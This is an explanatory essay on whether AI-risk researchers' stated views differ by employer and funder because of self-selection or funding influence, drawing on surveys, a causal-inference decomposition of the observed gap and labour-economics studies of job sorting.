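# Self-selection versus funding influence in researchers' views on AI risk

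## The correlation and the processes that could produce it

Researchers who study the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about how large those dangers are. Some work for the companies that build the most capable systems, some live on grants from philanthropists who want the risks reduced, and others hold university posts. Where researchers' views correlate with who pays them, an outsider may suspect that the money produced the views. The same correlation would also appear if researchers chose jobs that fitted the views they already held, or if employers and funders chose researchers for those views.

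A researcher's *stated view* is what they say about AI risk in a survey, paper, interview or post, which may differ from what they believe. It is often a probability, nicknamed p(doom), that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Stated views vary widely. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning who runs an AI company, says he is not worried, while Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI to start a nonprofit, puts the chance that AI kills everyone at about 80% (Alexander 2026, *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*). The *observed gap* is the difference in average stated view between two groups, such as company staff and academics, at one moment.

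### Who pays, and why each paymaster draws suspicion

*Frontier labs* are the companies that build the most capable general AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They also employ safety researchers. *Safety funders* are philanthropic or public bodies that pay for work on reducing risks from advanced AI. The largest is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, whose money comes mainly from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports that Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and was on track for more than $1 billion in 2026. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) ranks the OpenAI Foundation second, with an expected $250 million in 2026.

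These categories overlap. Universities pay professors' salaries, but outside money often funds their projects. Ohio State University's *Event Recap* lists a $500,000 award from Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic funder, to three of its faculty for AI safety research. The British government's AI Security Institute runs a fund of over £27 million for alignment research (work on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), and Manifund names Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft among the fund's backers. The OpenAI Foundation owns a large stake in OpenAI. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that much of the wealth of Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, another major donor, also depends on AI. Some funders try to avoid financial ties to AI companies. The Astralis Foundation takes no money from major AI companies or their employees, and Coefficient Giving says that by default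 it donates its equity in AI companies to a malaria charity. Still, a comparison between "lab money" and "safety money" will often include some of each on both sides.

People who suspect bias in reassuring claims about AI risk mostly suspect the labs. Evidence of harm can lead to regulation that cuts profits, so a company has reason to prefer research that finds little harm. In *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*, Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025) cite precedents from older industries. For instance, scientists with tobacco funding were less likely to find a link between second-hand smoke and lung cancer. Bak-Coleman and colleagues expect much the same influence from AI companies. AI research is also becoming more exposed to industry funding. Gnewuch (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, found a shift toward more industry-funded AI papers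 with more citations, but did not examine opinions about risk.

Safety funders face the opposite charge. In November 2025 David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, blamed American distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of wealthy donors. *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) reports that Sacks relied on the researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who had mapped hundreds of organisations and traced more than $1 billion of their money to a small circle of philanthropists. Open Philanthropy replied that leaders across the political spectrum share its view of the risks. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism (the movement many of these donors belong to), added that some wealthy people's belief in a risk is no argument against it. Weiss-Blatt's map is evidence of who funds the organisations, but it cannot show whether the people in them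 would think differently if someone else paid them.

Critics also accuse labs of sounding alarmed for financial gain. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, accusing the labs of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team there, backed him and put the odds of human extinction within a decade above 10%. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported that many people took Hubinger's post for either a blunder or calculated fear marketing ahead of Anthropic's stock market listing. *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* (Lennard, 2026) made a related charge against executives. Alexander describes another charge, that dire warnings help a few large companies persuade governments to shut out competitors, and answers that the leaders who give these warnings gave them before they had companies. Since critics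 have found financial motives for lab staff to sound either calm or frightened, such a motive is weak evidence about where a particular view came from.

### The dispute over incentives

In 2023, the psychologist Philip Tetlock and colleagues reported the results of a forecasting tournament. Superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting world events, gave far lower odds of extinction from AI than AI specialists did. Readers wanted to know why, and a short version of the argument followed.

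Critics argued that people who work on AI safety have a large financial and social stake in making the danger look big, because their jobs and standing depend on it. They also argued that people who overestimate the risk are more likely to become safety experts in the first place. This second claim is separate, because it says that people's opinions affect their choice of career, not that their careers affect their opinions.

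The other side accepted much of the second claim, agreeing that perhaps only people who put the risk above about one percent enter the field. But they argued that the same selection could affect forecasters. A forecaster who reached that conclusion may already have left for safety work, which would make the remaining forecasters look less worried than forecasters in general. They also argued that anyone who wanted money or fame had many better careers to choose from, and that people with these skills could find other work if the danger faded. Finally, they objected to the form of the argument, because one can say just as easily that AI developers gain by playing the risk down, or that researchers on nuclear war gain by playing theirs up.

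The reply about money is now only partly true. Coefficient Giving encourages its grantees to budget for higher salaries so that they can compete for talent. Safety work can still mean giving up money compared with working at a lab. When Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign a promise not to disparage the company, which Alexander says could have cost him $2 million in equity. But low pay only counters a claim about why people enter the field. Someone who took a pay cut out of conviction may find ten years later that their friendships and reputation depend on that conviction, which would make it hard to give up. An engineer who joined a lab out of curiosity and now holds its shares faces similar pressure to believe that the risk is low.

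### Selection, influence and access to evidence

*Self-selection* occurs when researchers choose jobs or grants that fit views they already hold. For example, a graduate student who thinks an AI catastrophe is likely might apply to a safety nonprofit, while a classmate who finds the idea far-fetched might look for work elsewhere. Their views would then differ by employer before either employer had a chance to change them.

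In *funder selection*, funders or employers choose people whose existing views or methods suit them. When the funder is an industry, this is usually called *industrial selection*. *Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (Holman and Bruner, 2017) illustrates it with heart drugs of the 1970s and 1980s. Drug companies sought out Joel Morganroth, a researcher who already favoured a quick test of whether such drugs worked. His stated views did not change afterwards, and he could honestly say that he did not hold them because of the money. The same process can occur when the funder is not a company or the favoured view is not reassuring. A philanthropy that pays for work on catastrophic risk has obvious reasons to pick people who think the risk is real, and Coefficient Giving says it expects to keep turning down many proposals, including good ones.

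*Selective exit* happens when people whose views do not fit leave a job or a field. Suppose a lab has six safety researchers, three who put the risk at 30% and three who put it at 10%, for an average of 20%. If two of the more worried researchers resign, the average falls to 15%, though nobody has changed their mind. Coxon's resignation would have lowered the average at Anthropic in the same way, and raised the average in whatever group he joined next.

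The remaining processes change something in the individual. *Influence on belief* occurs when funding or a job changes what a researcher believes. This need not involve dishonesty. A researcher may read what colleagues read and give a little more credit to arguments that make the work seem worthwhile. *Influence on speech* occurs when funding or a job changes what a researcher says but not what they believe. Bak-Coleman and colleagues note that scientists at technology companies generally work under broad non-disclosure agreements and need approval before they publish. An example in the other direction would be a grantee who has privately become less worried about AI risk but does not say so in the months before a grant renewal.

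A job can also change a researcher's views legitimately, by giving them access to better evidence. Companies are often the first to find problems with their products because they hold the data and run the tests. Bak-Coleman and colleagues point out, for example, that asbestos firms noticed lung disease among their own employees early. A researcher at an AI lab may become more worried after seeing a model misbehave in a test that no outsider has heard of, or less worried after seeing a safeguard work. Studying AI safety may change views in a similar way. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)? (2025)*, a survey of AI experts, found that those least familiar with safety research were also the least concerned. This could be because learning the arguments makes people worry, or because people who are already worried are more likely to learn them.

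Learning on the job counts as influence on belief under the definition above, because the belief would not have changed without the job. It competes with the suspicious reading because it gives outsiders a reason to trust the resulting view more. Telling the two apart requires knowing why the belief changed, not just how much.

### Splitting the observed gap

Statisticians have a standard way of writing down the difference between selection and influence. Give every researcher two possible stated views: Y₁, the view with the funding, and Y₀, the view without it. For someone who took the money, Y₀ is the *counterfactual view*, the one that person would have held had the funding or job been different. Write E[ ] for the average over a group, with the group named after the bar. A survey shows Y₁ for the funded and Y₀ for everyone else, so

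observed gap = E[Y₁ | funded] − E[Y₀ | not funded].

Subtract the funded group's average counterfactual view, E[Y₀ | funded], and add it back. The total is unchanged, and the terms regroup as

observed gap = E[Y₁ − Y₀ | funded] + (E[Y₀ | funded] − E[Y₀ | not funded]).

The gap in views between funded and unfunded researchers is the sum of influence and selection. Influence is the average change that funding made to recipients' views, and selection is the difference that would have existed between the two groups without the funding. Suppose that grantees of a safety funder now put the chance of catastrophe at 45% on average, that they would have said 40% without their grants, and that comparable researchers with no grant say 10%. Influence accounts for 45 − 40 = 5 points of the 35-point gap, and selection accounts for 40 − 10 = 30.

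*The Experimental Ideal*, a chapter on causal inference, introduces the same equation with an example about hospitals. In a 2005 American health survey, people who had spent a night in hospital during the past year rated their health at 2.79 on average, on a scale from 1 (excellent) to 5 (poor), compared with 2.07 for people who had not. This difference is more likely to arise because ill people go to hospital than because hospitals make people ill, and this selection can be large enough to hide a real benefit from treatment.

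The 40% does not appear in any survey, because the grantees did get their grants. The lecture notes *Potential Outcomes and Causal Inference* call this obstacle the fundamental problem of causal inference, a name the statistician Paul Holland gave it in 1986. One can observe a person with the treatment or without it, but never both. A survey taken at one time supplies the 45% and the 10%, but those two figures are consistent with any split between self-selection and funding influence.

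| Grantees' average view without the grant | Influence | Selection |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 35 points | 0 points |
| 40% | 5 points | 30 points |
| 45% | 0 points | 35 points |
| 60% | −15 points | 50 points |

In the last row, the grants made their recipients less worried, yet the survey results would be the same. Asking grantees what they would have said without the money does not solve this, since the answer is another stated view from the same people. A larger sample would only make the 45 and the 10 more precise. Telling the rows apart requires a credible substitute for the missing number, such as views recorded before the grant.

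Selection and influence can also have opposite effects. For example, a lab might hire people who would have estimated the risk at 30% had they not joined, and working there might lower their estimate to 20%. If academics estimate it at 10%, lab staff would be 10 points more alarmed than academics, even though the job had made them 10 points less alarmed. If the job had lowered their estimate to 10%, the two groups would not differ. Alexander's observation that people at AI companies are no more likely to raise the alarm than people outside them therefore counts against the idea that only people paid by these companies are alarmed, but it is compatible with the job having a considerable influence on their views in either direction.

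The first term combines changes in what researchers believe with changes in what they say publicly. Of the 5 points in the grantee example, 2 might be a real change of mind, from 40% to 42%, and the other 3 a habit of rounding up in public. The second term combines self-selection, funder selection and selective exit. Selection and influence also reinforce one another. For example, a mildly worried student applies for a grant, the funder prefers that student to a less worried applicant, and several years among worried colleagues then raise the student's estimate. Both selection and influence shape this career, so evidence of one does not rule out the other.

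The equation leaves out any effect that a grant to one researcher has on other researchers' views. In the case Holman and Bruner describe, the quick test for heart drugs gradually became the default, and researchers without industry money adopted it too. If funding also changes the views of unfunded researchers, the observed gap shrinks, and a survey comparing funded with unfunded researchers will miss the change that both groups share.

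## How views differ by employer and funder in surveys

A survey taken at one time can show how large the gap between two groups is and which group is more worried about AI risk, but not how much of the gap comes from self-selection and how much from funding influence. In the surveys described below, the largest gap is between people who work on AI safety and other AI researchers. Company staff and academics differ much less, and which group seems more worried depends on the question.

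### Safety researchers and other AI researchers

For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field emailed a questionnaire to 1,090 people and received 111 replies (10%). Most people on the mailing list had written papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. Field added about 100 PhD students, about 20 LinkedIn contacts, and researchers from the Cambridge ERA:AI Fellowship, a safety research programme with which Field was affiliated.

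Respondents rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). On average, safety researchers firmly rejected the statement that catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated (1.57), while academics (3.27) and industry staff (3.57) leaned slightly toward accepting it. Six of the nine statements bear most directly on risk. One of these six mentions artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Field defined as AI that does science and engineering research better than the best human scientists.

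| Statement (shortened) | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry | Less worried: academics or industry? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 | Industry |
| Future AIs will be tools without goals | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 | Industry |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 | Industry |
| AGI is too far away to worry about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 | Academics |
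| We can always turn off AIs that misbehave | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 | Academics |
| Safety work often wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 | Academics |

Very few safety researchers answered. Field gives percentages for each occupation, not head counts, but the averages for safety researchers match what seven answers would produce, and those for industry and academia fit about 14 and 55. Even so, the 1.7-point gap between safety researchers and academics on the "overstated" question is unlikely to be due to chance. Given how widely answers varied, the standard error (the typical size of a chance error) is about half a point.

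A bigger problem than chance is that most of the safety researchers came from one fellowship. Their average may reflect the people that programme attracts and accepts, and safety researchers elsewhere might answer differently.

The gap is also weak evidence about the influence of money, because Field asked people what they worked on. Someone studying AI safety at OpenAI, at a university or on a philanthropic grant could choose "AI safety researcher". Few people would spend their careers on a danger they considered overstated, so self-selection alone could produce a gap this large. The averages could look the same if the work itself had changed their views.

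### Academics and company staff

Academics and industry staff gave much more similar answers. Their largest difference in the table is 0.43 points, on whether safety work wastes time, and with only about 14 industry answers, a difference of that size could easily be chance. The direction of the differences also varies by question. Industry staff were more inclined to call catastrophic risks overstated, but academics were more inclined to think AGI too distant to worry about. A critic could quote the first result to argue that companies breed complacency, and a defender could quote the second in reply, but neither is strong evidence.

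A much larger survey also found modest differences. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, report on a University College London (UCL) survey that ran from 20 June to 22 July 2024. They invited 99,516 people who had written AI-related papers and analysed 4,260 responses. Their stated response rate of 7.6% counts everyone who started the questionnaire, but about 5.3% of the people invited finished it. Of the respondents, 77% worked in universities or research organisations and 23% in industry or the public sector.

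Industry researchers were more likely than researchers in other sectors to agree that the public worries too much about the risks of AI, which fits the suspicion that companies encourage reassuring views. But the sectors gave statistically similar answers on whether most people fail to understand the potential risks. They also hardly differed on a question that plainly affects company interests, with 47% of academics and 43% of industry researchers saying that AI companies should need creators' explicit permission to train models on their text or images.

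O'Donovan and colleagues also asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Respondents in firms mentioned hype more often than others did (7% against 4%) and job losses slightly more often (9% against 7%). Almost no respondents in firms mentioned environmental damage, compared with 2% of university researchers. These differences are small, and again neither sector was consistently more worried than the other.

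About 126 of the 3,718 answers (3.4%) named existential risk, meaning extinction or some other irreversible catastrophe. If people outside universities and research organisations gave a proportionate share of these answers, about 29 came from them, which is too few to reveal a modest difference between sectors. O'Donovan and colleagues do not list existential risk among the sector differences they found.

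The 3.4% figure measures what people worry about most, and a researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 5% may still worry more about misinformation. The figure also depends on how the answers are sorted. Separate categories covered alignment and control (4.0%), advanced AI (2.0%), unspecified safety fears (1.6%) and human disempowerment (1.0%). Adding these to existential risk gives at most 12%, since one answer could fall into several categories.

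In a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers by the research group AI Impacts, the wording of the question affected whether academics or industry researchers were more concerned. The group received 738 responses from about 17% of the researchers it contacted. Academics were more concerned than industry researchers when asked for the probability that AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, but industry researchers were more concerned when the question was specifically about this happening because people could not control advanced AI.

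Losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction, so extinction by that route cannot be more likely than extinction from AI by any route. Yet across all respondents, the median answer was 10% for extinction from loss of control and 5% for extinction from AI in general. Different random groups answered the two questions, so no individual need have contradicted themselves. AI Impacts suggested that the discrepancy was either noise or the known tendency to judge a vivid, specific story more likely than a vague one. If the median can double when the wording changes, a gap between sectors on one of these questions is weak evidence about the sectors.

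"Industry" in these surveys is also much broader than the frontier labs. A machine learning engineer at a bank or a car manufacturer counts as industry and may have no more stake in the reputation of Anthropic or OpenAI than a professor does. Even a precise industry average could therefore hide a large difference in views between researchers at the labs and those at other companies.

### Inside the frontier labs

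Interviews give more detail about the labs, but from a very small sample. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) invited 182 researchers and interviewed 25 in August and September 2025. Seven worked at frontier labs, four had previously worked at one, nine were academics, and five worked at other companies or nonprofits. The interviews covered AI systems that do AI research and a possible "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems build ever better successors until the process no longer needs people.

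Twenty of the 25 participants named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Lab researchers mostly saw a clear path to automation through gradual improvements, whereas academics more often saw obstacles that would require new ideas. Former lab staff had mixed views on how clear the path was. The participants who expressed little concern were largely academics.

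Lab researchers were therefore more alarmed than academics about AI automating its own development, the reverse of the result on Field's "overstated" statement. Part of the reason may be that the academics doubted the technology would work. People who do not expect AI to automate its own development have little reason to fear it, so their lack of alarm is weak evidence of how dangerous they would consider such a system if someone built it.

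Participants explained the divide in several ways. Some at the labs said that committed believers tend to leave academia for the labs, which is self-selection. More sceptical participants said that labs depend on investors and so gain by exaggerating what their systems can do. If lab staff repeat these exaggerations without believing them, funding has influenced only what they say, although some may come to believe them.

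Other explanations concerned universities. One participant said that academics who raise the idea of an intelligence explosion risk being ridiculed as cranks, and another described a fear of losing funding. A professor added that academic culture rewards criticism. If academics keep quiet for these reasons, they may be more worried than they sound, and the gap in beliefs would be smaller than the gap in stated views.

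Lab researchers also pointed to their own experience. One former lab researcher recalled that people at the labs had heard arguments for why progress would stall, and had then seen those arguments proved wrong. This is the access to evidence described in the previous section. But people who have watched a trend continue for several years may also become too confident that it will go on.

All of these explanations could be true at once, and the interviews cannot show how much each contributes. The explanations are also opinions, and some flatter the people who give them, as when lab researchers say they have seen more than academics, or academics say that labs exaggerate. The remark that believers join labs is more telling from lab staff, because it gives outsiders a reason to discount the agreement within labs.

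The way Field and colleagues recruited participants also limits the comparison. They contacted people who had written papers on self-improving AI and people from related workshops. They found ten of the 25 participants through recommendations and professional contacts, including some from the MATS programme, which trains AI safety researchers. Even the academics were therefore unusually likely to have thought about the subject. Field alone devised the themes for analysing the interviews, and an AI model, Claude, sorted the participants' positions into categories.

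### Fast progress, catastrophe and caution

Staff at Anthropic, a frontier lab, expect faster AI progress than the US public does. In *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) found that 91% of Anthropic staff expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of US adults. Over half the staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, compared with 5% of US workers.

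A Korean summary of the study, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (Park, 2026), gives more detail on the method. Anthropic polled 1,334 employees from all its departments between 9 and 12 August 2026. The polling firm Morning Consult surveyed 10,980 adults from an opt-in online panel between 11 and 23 August and weighted their answers to match the US population. Anthropic did not weight its employees' answers.

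The public could answer "don't know", while staff could only skip questions. Between 12% and 21% of the public chose "don't know", depending on the question, and Sacher and colleagues left those answers out. Counting those respondents as not expecting a Nobel-level discovery would lower the public's figure from 39% to between 31% and 34%, widening the 52-point gap with staff. When Morning Consult repeated the questions with 7,613 adults in September, the figure was 44%, which would narrow the gap by only about 5 points.

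The 52-point gap doesn't isolate how working at Anthropic affects researchers' views, because the staff included people who are not researchers and the comparison group was the general public. AI experts in general differ sharply from the public. Eileen Yam of the Pew Research Center, which has surveyed both groups, told the podcast host Robert Wiblin in an interview recorded in September 2025 that the public was much more apprehensive about AI than the experts. If university AI researchers were asked Anthropic's questions, most of them might side with the staff. Without such a comparison group, nobody can say how much of the gap is associated with the employer and how much with knowing about AI.

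Sacher and colleagues suggest that Anthropic staff and the public have different experiences of AI. In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong. The groups therefore seemed to reason similarly about the labour market but disagree about how capable AI would become. Staff also reported much larger benefits already, with 59% saying that AI cut the time for a suitable task to a quarter or less, compared with 26% of US adults who used AI at work.

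Anthropic staff see a great deal of AI at work. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August, interactive AI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) worked six times as many hours as employees did. Experience on the job could therefore plausibly have raised employees' expectations. But people who already expected rapid progress would also have had more reason to join Anthropic, and the similar reasoning about unemployment does not count against this second explanation. Asking new employees about their expectations before their first day would help to separate the two explanations.

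None of these questions was about whether AI would be dangerous. One person who expects a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 may hope for a cure for a disease, while another may fear that a system capable of such a discovery could escape human control. In the UCL survey, researchers who considered AGI inevitable were more likely than those who did not to name existential risk or alignment as their main worry (5% against 1%), but they were also much more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible.

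Support for going slowly is also separate from how alarmed people are about AI. When Field asked when humanity should build AGI, most safety researchers chose "eventually, but not soon". Industry staff were more divided, with a little over a third preferring rapid development, yet they were also the group least inclined to say that safety work wastes time. Someone can consistently want AI soon and think safety research will help to deliver it, but that view is hard to place on a single scale from reassured to alarmed.

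If a lab's commercial interests shaped its staff's views in the simplest way, we would expect staff to predict impressive capabilities and play down the dangers. The Anthropic survey fits the first prediction. Evidence on the second conflicts. Industry staff in Field's survey were slightly more likely than academics to call the risks overstated, but lab researchers in the interviews were more worried than academics about automated AI research. Reporting only one of these questions could therefore make a company's staff seem more or less worried about AI than they are.

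### Non-response and the people who run the surveys

Most people ignore survey invitations, and those who reply may hold different views from those who do not. Suppose 10% of the researchers in a field are very worried about extinction. If 15% of the worried researchers reply but only 5% of the others do, worried researchers will make up 25% of respondents. The overall response rate would be 6%, close to the share of people who completed the UCL survey.

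If worried people were more likely to reply in both universities and companies, both averages would be wrong in the same direction, and the gap between them might still be accurate. The comparison becomes misleading when worry affects replies differently in each sector. Suppose that 10% of researchers in both sectors were very worried, and that worried academics were no more likely to reply than other academics, while worried company staff were three times as likely to reply as their colleagues. A survey would then find 10% of academics and 25% of company staff very worried. Fear of an employer could have the opposite effect by keeping worried staff from answering, which a later section discusses.

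The AI Impacts surveys have attracted this objection most often because their figures on extinction are so widely quoted. Critics suspect that researchers who already worry about AI are more willing to answer questions about it. The organisers replied that their invitations gave few clues to the content, which made it harder for people to decide whether to respond based on their views about extinction. This precaution is reasonable but cannot rule out bias, since recipients who knew of AI Impacts could guess what it would ask. The UCL survey had a lower response rate, and O'Donovan and colleagues assume that it too attracted people interested in its questions. Non-response is therefore as much a reason for caution about the 3.4% from UCL as about the 5% median from AI Impacts.

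O'Donovan and colleagues also object to AI Impacts' framing of its 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers. They argue that asking for the probability of extinction treats researchers as forecasters with special access to the future and leaves no room for other ways of thinking about risk. They add that AI Impacts focuses on existential risk. The framing matters because even people who rarely think about extinction will give a probability when asked for one. An open question about people's greatest worry has the opposite weakness because it misses risks they take seriously but rank second.

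The people who run these surveys have interests and opinions too. Coefficient Giving has funded AI Impacts. Field carried out the 2025 survey at a safety fellowship, and all three interviewers in the later study listed the MATS safety programme as their affiliation. Anthropic surveyed its own employees and published the results. O'Donovan and colleagues call existential risks speculative and urge policymakers to concentrate on other harms. None of this shows that anyone altered an answer. But even honest survey designers can affect the results by choosing whom to invite and what to ask, so agreement between teams with opposing interests would be stronger evidence than another large survey from one of them.

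### Employers recorded, funders unknown

The surveys described here classify respondents by employer or occupation and don't report who funds their research. These categories are a poor substitute for funding data, because a professor whose laboratory depends on a safety funder is counted as an academic, as is a colleague with an industry grant or no outside money. If safety money made professors more worried and company money made them less worried, the two effects could cancel out in the academic average.

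The seven or so safety researchers in Field's survey had the most distinctive views of any group. They may have had philanthropic money, lab salaries or university posts, and the published averages do not separate them by source of funding either. The results therefore support claims about the views of people who work on safety, but not about the views of people paid by safety funders, who are the subject of accusations of a funded "doomer" movement.

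If surveys included a question about funding, analysts could compare, for example, professors who have safety grants with professors in the same department who don't. The question would need to cover past and present funding, since a researcher who left a lab last year may still hold its shares, and a new grantee has had little time to change their views. Even then, a gap between grantees and others could have existed before the grantees received any money. Surveying the same people repeatedly could show whether the gap came first.

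## How researchers sort themselves into and out of jobs

Suppose a frontier lab and a university both offer jobs to two new graduates, Asha and Ben. The lab pays $200,000 a year more, but both graduates feel uneasy about helping to build more powerful AI. Asha puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 2% and would put up with the unease for an extra $50,000 a year. Ben puts the chance at 30% and would want an extra $300,000. Asha therefore joins the lab and Ben joins the university. The university ends up with the more worried recruit, although neither employer asked about AI risk.

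Researchers choosing a job weigh the pay, how interesting the work is, who their colleagues would be, and whether the work feels right. Opinions about AI risk mostly affect whether it feels right, but the same opinion can make a job feel right to one person and wrong to another. A third hypothetical graduate, Carla, also puts the chance of catastrophe at 30% but thinks a lab full of careful people is less likely to cause one. She might take the lab job even if it paid less than the university. Ben and Carla would give the same answer in a survey but choose different employers because they disagree about what would reduce the risk.

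Higher pay can weaken this sorting. If the lab offered $350,000 more than the university, Ben would join too, and the average worry among the lab's researchers would rise.

Scientists accept lower pay for conditions they value. Stern's *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (2004) compared the job offers that individual postdoctoral biologists received. Firms that let scientists publish offered about 25% less on average. The result depended on comparing offers made to the same person, which controls for differences in ability.

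Individual scientists vary widely around this average. In *The Price of Silence*, Sauermann and Roach asked 1,400 junior life scientists for the lowest salary they would accept in industrial research jobs that differed only in the chance to publish. Some wanted much higher pay to give up publishing, while others cared little and a few seemed to find it a burden. In a later survey of more than 1,900 PhD candidates, *Not all scientists pay to be scientists* (Sauermann and Roach, 2014), some were again unwilling to give up publishing.

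A secretive firm can therefore fill its posts cheaply with people who never much wanted to publish. Some researchers at frontier labs may have minded the restrictions on publishing less than the people who turned the job down, though outsiders may take their silence as a sign that the employer is stopping them from speaking.

### Preferences recorded before the first job

Recording people's preferences before they take a job helps show that the preference led to the job, and not the reverse. Roach and Sauermann (2010), in *A taste for science?*, surveyed over 400 science and engineering PhD students. They measured each student's "taste for science", meaning a desire for independence, publishing and recognition from peers, and an interest in basic research. Students who preferred a career in industry had a weaker taste for science than those who preferred academia, and cared more about salary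 and access to resources. But the study did not record which careers the students ended up in.

For *Can Early-Stage Startups Hire Talented Scientists and Engineers?* (Roach and Sauermann, 2022), the same economists surveyed 10,781 PhD students at 39 American universities in 2010 or 2013, with a response rate of 30%. Follow-up surveys and online career profiles then showed where 92% of the students went to work.

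One of their analyses compares 5,486 students who either took research jobs in industry or stayed in academia. Before graduating, the students rated on five-point scales how important pay and autonomy were to them and how interesting they found various kinds of work. The analysis estimates how a one-point difference in each rating relates to the odds of going into industry, holding the other ratings, field, university and personal background constant. The published coefficients are differences in the logarithm of the odds, so a coefficient of 0.341 multiplies the odds by e^0.341, or about 1.41. The last column applies each multiplier to a student who would otherwise have a 50% chance of entering industry.

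| Rating one point higher | Coefficient | Odds of industry multiplied by | 50% chance becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance of pay | +0.341 | 1.41 | 58% |
| Interest in commercial work | +0.277 | 1.32 | 57% |
| Interest in basic research | −0.258 | 0.77 | 44% |
| Importance of autonomy | −0.434 | 0.65 | 39% |

If a student had a 50% chance of entering industry, an otherwise identical classmate who rated pay one point higher and autonomy one point lower would have about a 68% chance. The rank of a student's department, which Roach and Sauermann used as a measure of ability, made no significant difference.

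For the 2,394 students who went into industrial research, the study also separates the applicants' choices from the employers'. Among those who had preferred to join a startup rather than found one, 58% applied to at least one startup, compared with 40% of those who had preferred established firms. When startups made offers, they mostly favoured applicants from higher-ranked departments, and applicants' career preferences made little difference. About 24% of the students who had preferred to join a startup ended up working in one, compared with about 7% of those who had preferred an established firm. Startup staff also earned about 17% less at first than comparable staff elsewhere, so many of them seem to have accepted lower pay to do the work they wanted.

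An employer can thus end up with staff who share an outlook without screening for it. Frontier labs and safety funders may well screen too, since they can read what applicants have written about AI risk. Roach and Sauermann, by contrast, assumed that employers usually could not see applicants' preferences.

Students' future employers cannot have caused preferences that the students reported up to three years before starting work, but other people may have shaped them. Students were more likely to prefer startups if their university laboratory encouraged such careers. Similarly, a supervisor may influence a student's opinion about AI risk, and a funder may influence the supervisor's, so even a view recorded before a first job may reflect their influence.

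None of these studies measured views on AI risk. They make it plausible that such views also influence which jobs researchers take or leave, since opinions can affect how much someone values a job. But they can't show how much of the difference in views between lab staff and other researchers comes from this sorting.

### Views that came before the money

A rougher check for AI is to use the public record to see whether someone published a view before funders offered large sums for holding it. If they did, those sums did not produce the view. Several of the best-known people who have warned about AI published their views before funders offered such sums.

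Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist, co-founded the Singularity Institute in 2000 to speed up the arrival of advanced AI. He then came to see such AI as dangerous, and argued in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008) that it could wipe out humanity. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had already listed badly programmed superintelligence among the possible causes of human extinction in *Existential Risks* (2002). Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, co-wrote a 1995 textbook that asked what would happen if AI research succeeded. In 2014 he joined Stephen Hawking and two other physicists in a newspaper article warning that creating AI might be the last event in human history.

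Large grants came later. In January 2015 Elon Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies. That July the institute awarded about $7 million to 37 projects, including $1.5 million for a research centre under Bostrom and a smaller grant for Russell. In 2016 Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, gave $500,000 to Yudkowsky's institute and about $5.6 million to a new centre that Russell led.

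Bostrom's warning therefore came 13 years before the large grant, and Yudkowsky's came eight years before Open Philanthropy's grant. Russell's case is less clear, because the textbook raised a question without giving an alarming answer, and the explicit warning of 2014 came only a year before the grants. Yudkowsky also depended on private donors from the start, but their first donations were hardly meant to encourage worry about AI, since the institute's original purpose was to hasten advanced AI.

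Other researchers had also taken positions by then. Krakovna (2015), in *What AI Researchers Say About Risks from AI*, summarised a review by the blogger Scott Alexander of prominent professors and industry scientists who had made several strong statements about advanced AI. Alexander found that worried and sceptical researchers disagreed less than their reputations suggested. Both sides wanted a few capable people to begin work on the problem, and neither wanted panic or a ban on AI research. The summary appeared in May 2015, after Musk's gift but two months before the Future of Life Institute awarded its grants, so anyone who first spoke up that spring could have known that money was coming. Alexander also chose researchers for their strong statements, so the review cannot show how common either position was.

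Some founders of frontier labs had also described both the promise and the danger of AI before they had a company to promote. Shane Legg's doctoral thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence* (2008), ended by suggesting that careful preparation might avert disaster and bring unprecedented prosperity. Legg co-founded DeepMind two years later. In February 2015, Sam Altman wrote on a personal blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. That June, six months before OpenAI launched, Altman told a conference that AI would probably end the world but would create great companies first.

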